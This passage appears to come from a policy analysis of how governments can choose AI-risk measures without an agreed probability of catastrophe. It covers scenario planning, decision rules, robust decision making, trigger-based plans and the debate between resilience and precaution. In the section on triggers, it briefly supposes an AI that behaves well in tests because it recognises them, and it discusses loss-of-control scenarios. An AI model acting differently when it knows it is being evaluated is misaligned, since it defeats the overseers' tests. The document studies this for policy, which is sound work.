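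Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write the stories and another judge how likely they are. In their procedure, which they call dark speculation, an agency writes a detailed account of a catastrophe and sends it to insurance underwriters, who estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The agency combines their answers with estimates for events that have already happened, publishes the result and writes another story.

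Suppose AI accidents of familiar kinds cost a country £300 million a year. An agency also describes two disasters that have not yet happened. The first is a faulty AI update that stops all card payments for a week, which underwriters expect once in 100 years at a cost of £20 billion, or £200 million a year on average. The second is a long winter power cut, which they expect once in 1,000 years at a cost of £500 billion, or £500 million a year. The total expected loss is £1 billion a year, and an analyst who counted only past accidents would miss 70% of it.

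Having different people write the scenarios and estimate their probabilities should help, because underwriters with no attachment to a frightening scenario can give it a low probability. A scenario can also be useful whatever its probability. If it includes a point at which somebody could have stopped the disaster, officials can prepare to act at that point.

The proposal's mathematics, however, depends on generous assumptions. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' estimates of losses, but assume that these errors average zero. When they show how underwriters could correct a story that exaggerates the danger, they also assume that the underwriters' errors about frequency get smaller as the imagined disaster gets bigger. For AI the opposite seems more likely, since there is much more evidence about payment failures than about human extinction. In their main precedent,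 the US terrorism insurance exercise, insurers mostly estimate how much an attack would cost them, so the exercise provides little evidence that underwriters can judge how often unprecedented events will happen.

The method also excludes, by design, risks that build up slowly. It could miss a future in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer regain control, because that future may contain no single disaster for an underwriter to price.

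### From scenarios to preparations

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than build plans around a single estimate. They compare AI to a war over Taiwan, which military planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is. If credible forecasts for AGI run from the late 2020s to the 2050s, planners can write one scenario near each end and ask what they would regret not having started. Sarma and colleagues would prioritize scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and lack adequate preparation. They think tools developed for hard cases often work in easier ones too.

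Different policies can then depend on different evidence. Security measures should take effect when a company demonstrates a dangerous capability, even if nobody can buy the system yet. Help for displaced workers can wait until the effects on jobs are visible, but governments need to build retraining and benefit systems years beforehand.

This approach avoids arguments about whether the risk is 5% or 10%, but it still requires judgements about probability. Calling a scenario plausible means judging it likely enough to deserve attention, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about that too. Sarma and colleagues recognise a related danger, that the threat of catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending if preparing too little always seems worse than preparing too much.

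In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) start from what a government needs to be able to do. They define a capability as an action and its target, such as containing an AI system that a company has already deployed. They collected 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each group, they chose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios that covered the combinations of answers.

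They then judged each capability against each scenario, asking whether the capability was relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. They also scored how well it would work and how much harm it might do to others. A government can use the results to choose capabilities by its own rule. A cautious one might choose those that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, while another might insure only against the worst cases.

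In a pilot, the team covered 13 of 65 capabilities, and at most two people rated each one. Coordinating national institutions and acting jointly with other countries came out near the top under most ranking rules. But when the team counted only capabilities that would decide the outcome of a crisis, coordinating national institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed system qualified in 32%. The capabilities required only in existential scenarios were all forms of containment. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a government with 11 might be little better off than one with none.

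Mengesha and colleagues treat these rankings as tentative, which seems right given how few people produced them. Their easiest suggestions to carry out don't depend on the exact order. A government could decide now which agency would lead in each kind of AI crisis, and check whether officials have working contacts at AI companies and with foreign regulators.

The method still depends on which scenarios planners include. A flu pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't anticipate the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. In the US, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a national list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism. If planners simply count scenarios, a capability that helps only against terrorism scores 80%, and one that helps in every other kind of disaster scores 20%, however likely each disaster is. Mengesha and colleagues accept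 that a set of scenarios without probabilities still isn't neutral, because the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden weighting. Sampling scenarios systematically makes the choices visible, and computers can search thousands of futures, but people still decide which factors can vary.

Scenarios without probabilities also don't show officials how much to spend. Suppose a medium-sized country would have to spend £100 million to set up the legal power to shut down data centres. The power would prevent £2 billion of damage in one of four scenarios, where growth is fast and the response is weak, and would be useless in the other three. If officials compare average costs and benefits, the power is worth setting up only if that scenario is more than 5% likely. If they treat the four scenarios as equally likely, they are assuming a probability of 25% without any evidence for it.

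A defender of scenarios can reply that officials need only judge whether the probability is above or below 5%. If officials disagree about that, the scenarios have clarified what the country would be buying but not whether it is worth the money.

### Whether scenarios improve decisions

There is little good evidence that scenario planning works. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, observe that most of the literature explains how to do it and asserts that it is effective, but rarely supports this with robust or standardised evidence. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research and also found a shortage of studies on how scenarios influence policy. It found that even well-made scenarios can have no effect if they contain irrelevant information, lack the support of key people or have no proper place in the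 organisation that should use them.

Shell's success is weak evidence that scenario planning works, because companies whose scenarios failed to anticipate events are less likely to become famous for them. The Government Office for Science says that departments have used its first AI scenarios widely, which shows that there is demand for them but not that they improved any decisions. Sarma and colleagues mention exercises from 2024 in which participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Scenarios can evidently change what people recommend, but nobody knows whether those changes were improvements.

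Researchers could test this more directly by randomly giving some planning teams scenarios and others forecasts, then putting all the teams through a simulated crisis that appeared in neither. If the teams with scenarios responded faster or noticed more of the gaps in their plans, that would be much better evidence than reports from satisfied users, although it would still come from a crisis that the researchers had been able to imagine.

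## Choosing a policy without an agreed probability

Officials may agree on a policy even if they never agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Whether they do depends on the downsides of each policy if AI turns out to be fairly safe, and on how much it would help if AI turns out to be dangerous.

Suppose a minister can let AI companies carry on as they are, require safeguards such as outside testing and tighter security, or halt the development of more powerful systems. She doesn't know whether she lives in a low-hazard world, where advanced AI is fairly easy to control, or a high-hazard world, where it is very hard.

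| Loss from each policy | Low-hazard world | High-hazard world |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 100 |
| Safeguards | 5 | 40 |
| Halt | 35 | 10 |

The numbers are only illustrative. Safeguards slow companies down a little and prevent much of the damage. A halt gives up new medicines and economic growth, and some danger remains because somebody may break it.

### Which side of the threshold

Let p be the probability that the minister is in the high-hazard world. The expected loss, which weights each loss by its probability, is 100p for carrying on, 5 + 35p for safeguards and 35 − 25p for a halt. Carrying on is best if p is below about 7.7%, safeguards if p is between that and 50%, and a halt if p is above 50%.

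Advisers who put p at 10% and 45% disagree a great deal about AI, but both should recommend safeguards, so the minister doesn't need to know which of them is right. Advisers who say 3% and 12% should recommend different policies, so their disagreement is worth investigating. Disagreement about p affects the choice of policy when the estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Small errors in estimating p near a threshold also add little to the expected loss. If p is really 7%, choosing safeguards raises the expected loss only from 7 to 7.45.

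The thresholds depend on how bad the minister thinks a catastrophe would be. If she multiplies all the high-hazard losses by 100, because she also counts the future generations who would never live, safeguards are better than carrying on once p is above about 0.08%, and a halt is better than safeguards once p is above about 1%. An adviser who puts p at 3% would then switch from recommending carrying on to recommending a halt, even though their view of AI hasn't changed.

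If the minister multiplies the losses by a million, carrying on is wrong unless p is below about 1 in 12 million. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should decide what to do. The comparison is fair when p is tiny and the stakes are almost unlimited. But it is a poor objection to someone who believes p is 20%, because that person would support safeguards even with the original losses.

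### Rules that need no probability

The statisticians Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage each proposed a rule for people who can't or won't put a number on p. Wald's rule, maximin, is to choose the policy with the least bad worst case. Savage's rule, minimax regret, is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret in a given scenario is its loss minus the smallest loss any available policy would produce in that scenario.

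| | Worst loss | Regret if hazard is low | Regret if hazard is high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Safeguards | 40 | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Halt | 35 | 35 | 0 | 35 |

The minister would order a halt under Wald's rule and require safeguards under Savage's.

Wald's rule ranks policies only by their worst case. A decision-maker who follows it would order a halt even if she were 99% sure that the hazard was low. At that probability, a halt has an expected loss of about 35, compared with about 5 for safeguards.

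Savage's rule uses more of the table, but its result can change when somebody adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose an official proposes a permanent ban on making advanced AI chips, with a loss of 60 if the hazard is low and none if it is high. The lowest possible loss under high hazard falls from 10 to 0, so the largest regret for safeguards rises from 30 to 40. The largest regret is still 35 for a halt and is 60 for the chip ban. The minister would now order a halt instead of safeguards, although the losses from both are unchanged. A campaigner who wanted a halt could therefore get one by proposing a harsher measure.

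Both rules also depend on which worlds the minister considers. Suppose she adds a third world, in which AI is easy to control and people need it to stop an engineered pandemic. The losses there are 10 for carrying on, 20 for safeguards and 90 for a halt. With this world included, safeguards have the smallest worst-case loss as well as the smallest worst-case regret.

Anyone can invent a world in which a given policy fails badly, so the minister has to leave some worlds out, usually because they are too unlikely. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment openly excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or that it judges less likely than once in 100,000 years. Choosing which worlds to consider therefore still involves judging their likelihood, but more crudely than assigning probabilities would, because each world is either counted fully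 or ignored.

The choice of rule may matter less for some decisions than it does in this table. In Mengesha and colleagues' pilot study of emergency capabilities, most decision rules produced nearly the same ranking. If that result held with more raters, a government could start preparing before it had settled how cautious to be. But most of the preparations ranked in the pilot can be combined, whereas a government can't both halt AI development and let companies continue it.

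### Robust decision making

Real decisions involve far more than two worlds and three policies. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making to search larger sets of both by computer. The method grew out of a 1980s dispute at RAND about war simulations. While a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the conflict. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations gave insight rather than predictions. Lempert and colleagues would instead have asked whether the simulations could help the British decide what forces to bring.

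The method has five steps.

1. The people involved agree on what they are trying to achieve, which policies they could adopt and what they are unsure about. Analysts build a model that connects these.
2. The analysts run each policy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, including those that each side in the dispute expects.
3. A statistical program looks for the conditions that best separate the futures in which a policy fails from those in which it succeeds.
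4. The group compares the policies, and can ask how likely the dangerous conditions would have to be before another policy became the better choice.
5. The group revises the policies to deal with their weaknesses, and the analysts test them again.

We can do a small version of this with the minister's table by varying how well safeguards work. In the high-hazard world they reduce the loss from 100 to 40. If they reduced it to just 80, they would have the lowest expected loss only when p was between 20% and 30%. If the loss stayed above about 87, they would never be the best choice. The main weakness of the safeguards policy is therefore that safeguards might not work on very capable systems. The minister can do something about that, for instance by paying for better tests, even if her advisers never agree on p.

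Water planners have used robust decision making on a much larger scale. The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people, and nobody knows how far its flow will fall in a warmer climate. The Bureau of Reclamation, the US agency that operates the river's main dams, began exploring methods for planning under deep uncertainty in a 2012 study of the river, according to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022).

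The study combined many possible river flows with six patterns of demand and two sets of operating rules to produce 23,508 futures. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above an elevation of 1,000 feet. Existing management tended to fail when the river's long-run average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and there was also an eight-year drought with an average flow below 13 million. Such conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so planners could take them seriously without accepting any particular climate forecast.

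The analysts then tested four packages of measures, including desalination, recycling wastewater and using less water on farms. In futures with a declining flow, the two packages that protected Lake Mead best cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures cost around $5 billion but protected the reservoir less well. A 2015 follow-up study found that if a severe decline in flow was about 30% likely, probably none of the packages would be enough, and the region would need bigger changes such as water markets. Planners could then discuss whether the chance was above or below 30%, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

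The outcome so far is mixed. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) says that actions over the past two decades were not robust enough to stop the reservoirs from falling. This reflects only partly on the method, because the main operating rules date from 2007, before the study. But the seven states that share the river also failed to agree on long-term replacements after four years of consultation, despite having plenty of analysis. According to ENR's *Reclamation Draft EIS Maps Post-2026 Operations for Colorado River Dams*, the agency compared its options by how often the reservoirs stayed above set levels in hundreds of simulated futures. The simulations could show which plans protected the reservoirs, but the states still had to agree on who would give up water. Countries negotiating limits on AI would face a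 similar problem.

AI is also much harder to simulate than a river. Hydrologists have long records of the Colorado's flow and know how water moves through its dams. An early RAND study of climate policy is a closer comparison, because it had to model how people adopt new technologies. Its model had 30 uncertain inputs, and the analysts kept only simulated futures that matched economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000. Emissions by the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten across the 1,611 futures they kept. Even so, a combination of carbon taxes and technology subsidies had low regret across a wide range of futures, and also did best under Savage's rule.

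That result suggests that a model can be useful without predicting well. But the climate analysts could use fifty years of history to reject bad models, and there is no history of superintelligence to test models against. A simulation of AI policy could still reveal, for example, that a plan fails whenever two countries refuse to cooperate. It would provide much weaker evidence that a plan succeeds, because the model might omit the real danger.

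Analysts also introduce judgements about likelihood when they choose which futures to simulate. Suppose a safeguard fails whenever a system's hacking ability scores above 50. If analysts simulate scores evenly from 0 to 100, the safeguard succeeds in half of the futures. If they simulate scores from 0 to 200, it succeeds in a quarter. A minister who chose the policy that succeeded in the most futures would be relying on the analysts' choice of range, even though the analysts never claimed to know how likely any score is.

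The results also depend on how analysts combine uncertainties. If hostile governments and failed safeguards each appear in 10% of the simulated futures, they appear together in 1% if analysts vary them independently, and in 10% if one always comes with the other. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* examines this problem on the Colorado River and warns that such hidden assumptions could change which policies look most robust. Analysts can repeat the exercise with different ranges and different links between the uncertainties. If the same policy keeps doing well, the assumptions probably don't matter much.

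### Plans with triggers

A government can also make a policy robust by planning to change it. Planners first identify the assumptions that would ruin the plan if wrong. They can then make those assumptions less likely to fail, prepare responses in case they do, and decide which signs to watch. A trigger is the level of a sign at which planners act.

The Colorado analysts simulated plans of this kind. Each year, the simulated managers checked the level of the two largest reservoirs and the river's flow over the previous five years, and started the next project on their list when these fell below set levels. Doing nothing led to high regret in dry futures, as did building everything in wet ones. The adaptive plans were more balanced, though some still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

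Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for two signs, AI completing weeks-long software projects and AI automating more than half of AI research. These signs would trigger only a review of plans, because officials can't foresee the right response. Sarma and colleagues also think security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, since building AI testing facilities too early would be a much smaller mistake than being unprepared for a dangerous capability. They think support for research and training should continue whatever the forecasts show.

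The trigger for automated research would need a more exact definition before anyone could rely on it. If AI does 90% of the tasks in AI research, but those tasks used to take only 40% of researchers' time, people could reasonably disagree about whether AI has automated half of the research. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI companies develop a common way to measure this.

Some AI developers have adopted their own triggers, known as if-then commitments, which require the company to take certain safety measures if a model reaches a specified dangerous capability. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the thresholds differ substantially between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. They also warn that disagreement about where a threshold lies can stop countries from acting together, as it has in climate negotiations.

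To see when triggers help, suppose the minister adopts safeguards and also prepares the monitoring and legal powers for a later halt. The preparations add 2 to her losses. In the high-hazard world, she loses 17 if the trigger gives enough warning and 42 if it doesn't. In the low-hazard world, she loses 7, unless a false alarm leads her to order a halt, in which case she loses 37. If p is 20%, the expected losses are:

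| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Safeguards alone | 12 |
| With a trigger that gives enough warning 80% of the time and no false alarms | 10 |
| With a trigger that gives enough warning 20% of the time and no false alarms | 13 |
| With a trigger that gives enough warning 80% of the time and a 20% chance of a false alarm | 14.8 |

A trigger is worth having only if it usually works in time and rarely goes off by mistake. Making it more sensitive helps it work in time but usually causes more false alarms.

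The faster AI improves and the more slowly governments act, the earlier the trigger for a halt has to be. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can work unsupervised for 16 weeks, and countries need 18 months to agree on a halt and enforce it. If the length of task AI can manage doubles every six months, it grows eightfold in those 18 months, so the trigger should be set at two weeks. If it doubles every three months, it grows 64-fold, and the trigger should be set at less than two days. A trigger based on projects lasting several weeks would then come far too late. Countries could fix this by using an earlier trigger, which would bring more false alarms, or by agreeing on the terms of a halt in advance so that they could act within weeks.

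There may also be no clear sign to watch for. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers how likely a useful warning is before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that the harm its authors expect from future systems is much greater than the harm current AI causes. A system that behaved well in tests because it recognised them would not set off a trigger based on those tests. Some philosophers also worry that successful safeguards will prevent the small accidents that might have persuaded the public to support a halt. A reservoir has none of these problems, because anyone can read the water level and it usually takes years to fall.

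### Resilience

People who disagree about AI policy often disagree about the losses in the minister's table as well as about p. Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative to restrictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They want governments to build resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes, and to prefer policies that are still helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They recommend four kinds of measure:

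- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press
- building expertise in government, funding research on risks and requiring developers to be transparent
- developing early warning systems and defences, and protecting whistleblowers
- encouraging competition and the open release of AI models

Narayanan and Kapoor think the first three kinds would help whatever happens with AI. They acknowledge that the last could make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommend pursuing it cautiously while being ready to change course. This is difficult to reconcile with their own test of robustness, because a government that changed course could stop future open releases but not undo past ones.

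They also oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) compares AI with nuclear weapons, which governments can partly control because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. In their view, AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and openly available models are only months behind the best ones. They accept that restricting access can give defenders a little more time, but a government that relied on it would be very vulnerable if a technical breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train.

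If they are right that restrictions would make things worse, the minister may not need a probability. Suppose a halt failed and left the country less prepared, so that the loss under a halt in the high-hazard world was 60 instead of 10. Safeguards would then be better than a halt in both worlds, and no value of p could justify a halt. This argument is stronger than the argument that nobody knows p, but it requires good evidence that a halt would make things worse.

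Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for resilience comes from computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders adopted these tools and had better access to the systems they were protecting, so the tools became mainly defensive. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that the transition was painful and that teenagers brought down major websites during it. For AI misuse, they would similarly strengthen the defences around hospitals and power grids, and have DNA synthesis companies screen their orders.

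These precedents are encouraging for harms that a society can survive and learn from, but they provide much less support for relying on resilience against extinction or permanent loss of control, because nobody could repair the defences after the first failure. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that such a failure is speculative and would require many separate defences to fail first.

### Precaution

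Advocates of precaution start from that irreversibility. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Is the Precautionary Principle Helpful* traces the precautionary principle to the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The most controversial part of the principle is that it can shift the burden of proof, so that a company has to show its product is safe before anyone has shown that it is dangerous.

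The Rio wording supports less than some advocates want. It covers only "cost-effective measures", so someone still has to compare the cost of a halt with the danger it prevents. A halt might also cause serious harm, as in the world where people need AI to stop a pandemic. A principle that forbade every policy that might cause irreversible harm could forbid all three of the minister's options.

A better argument for precaution is that a government can lift a halt later but can't reverse an extinction. Suppose pausing AI development for a few years adds 8 to the minister's loss, and research during the pause might reveal whether she is in the low-hazard or high-hazard world. If it does, she will resume development in the first and keep the halt in the second. With p at 20%, her expected loss is 10 if the research succeeds. If it fails, she will adopt safeguards and her expected loss is 20.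 Adopting safeguards immediately has an expected loss of 12, so the pause is worthwhile only if the research has more than an 80% chance of success. The argument from irreversibility therefore depends heavily on what people would learn during a pause.

Those who want an immediate halt usually reject the minister's numbers for safeguards because they believe nobody knows how to control systems smarter than people. They therefore expect testing and security to do little in the high-hazard world. If safeguards only reduced the loss there from 100 to 95, they would never be worthwhile, and a halt would be better than carrying on whenever p was above 28%. Many who call for a halt think p is far higher. Some would begin by building an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop AI development later. Governments could support this without agreeing that they will ever need it.

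### The costs of waiting

Opponents of early restrictions argue that delay gives up benefits and can add dangers. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but says their policy conclusions may be right. It argues that because AI is so powerful, Western countries must not slow their defences while their adversaries improve their ability to attack. This is a good reason to protect defensive uses of AI from restrictions, but a weaker objection to a halt that all the leading countries join and can verify, because the West's adversaries would then be slowing down too.

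Laws can also come too early to address the right danger. Amodei writes that rules drafted ahead of time were likely to create pointless work for companies while missing the most important risks. In 2025, Anthropic therefore backed laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that the evidence could support more precise rules later. Amodei runs a company that such rules would affect, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Like any plan with triggers, this approach works only if the evidence arrives early enough.

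Waiting to build government capacity has drawbacks too. *Radical Optionality* argues that because people are so uncertain about AI, governments should invest now in the ability to respond to many different outcomes. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND's Brian Jackson (2026) gives a reason that should appeal even to officials mainly concerned with international competition. Accidents, misuse and disruption reduce what a country gains from AI, so managing these risks well could give it an advantage over its rivals.

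Uncertainty about AI also makes it hard to be confident that restrictions would do harm, as a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay objected. Their later work partly supports this objection, saying that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits that restrictions would forgo and that a policy's effects are uncertain in direction as well as size. If the minister's loss from a halt in the low-hazard world could be anything from 10 to 60, the value of p above which a halt is better than safeguards could be anywhere from about 14% to 65%. Someone unsure of both p and the loss from a halt has no grounds for calling a halt clearly right or clearly wrong.

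Narayanan and Kapoor can still appeal to their principle that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom. But this principle is a value judgement and doesn't make restrictions more likely to fail. It is also weakest against measures that restrict very little. Both sides of the debate support transparency requirements, outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers, yet in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were still waiting for the US federal government to take concrete action on them.
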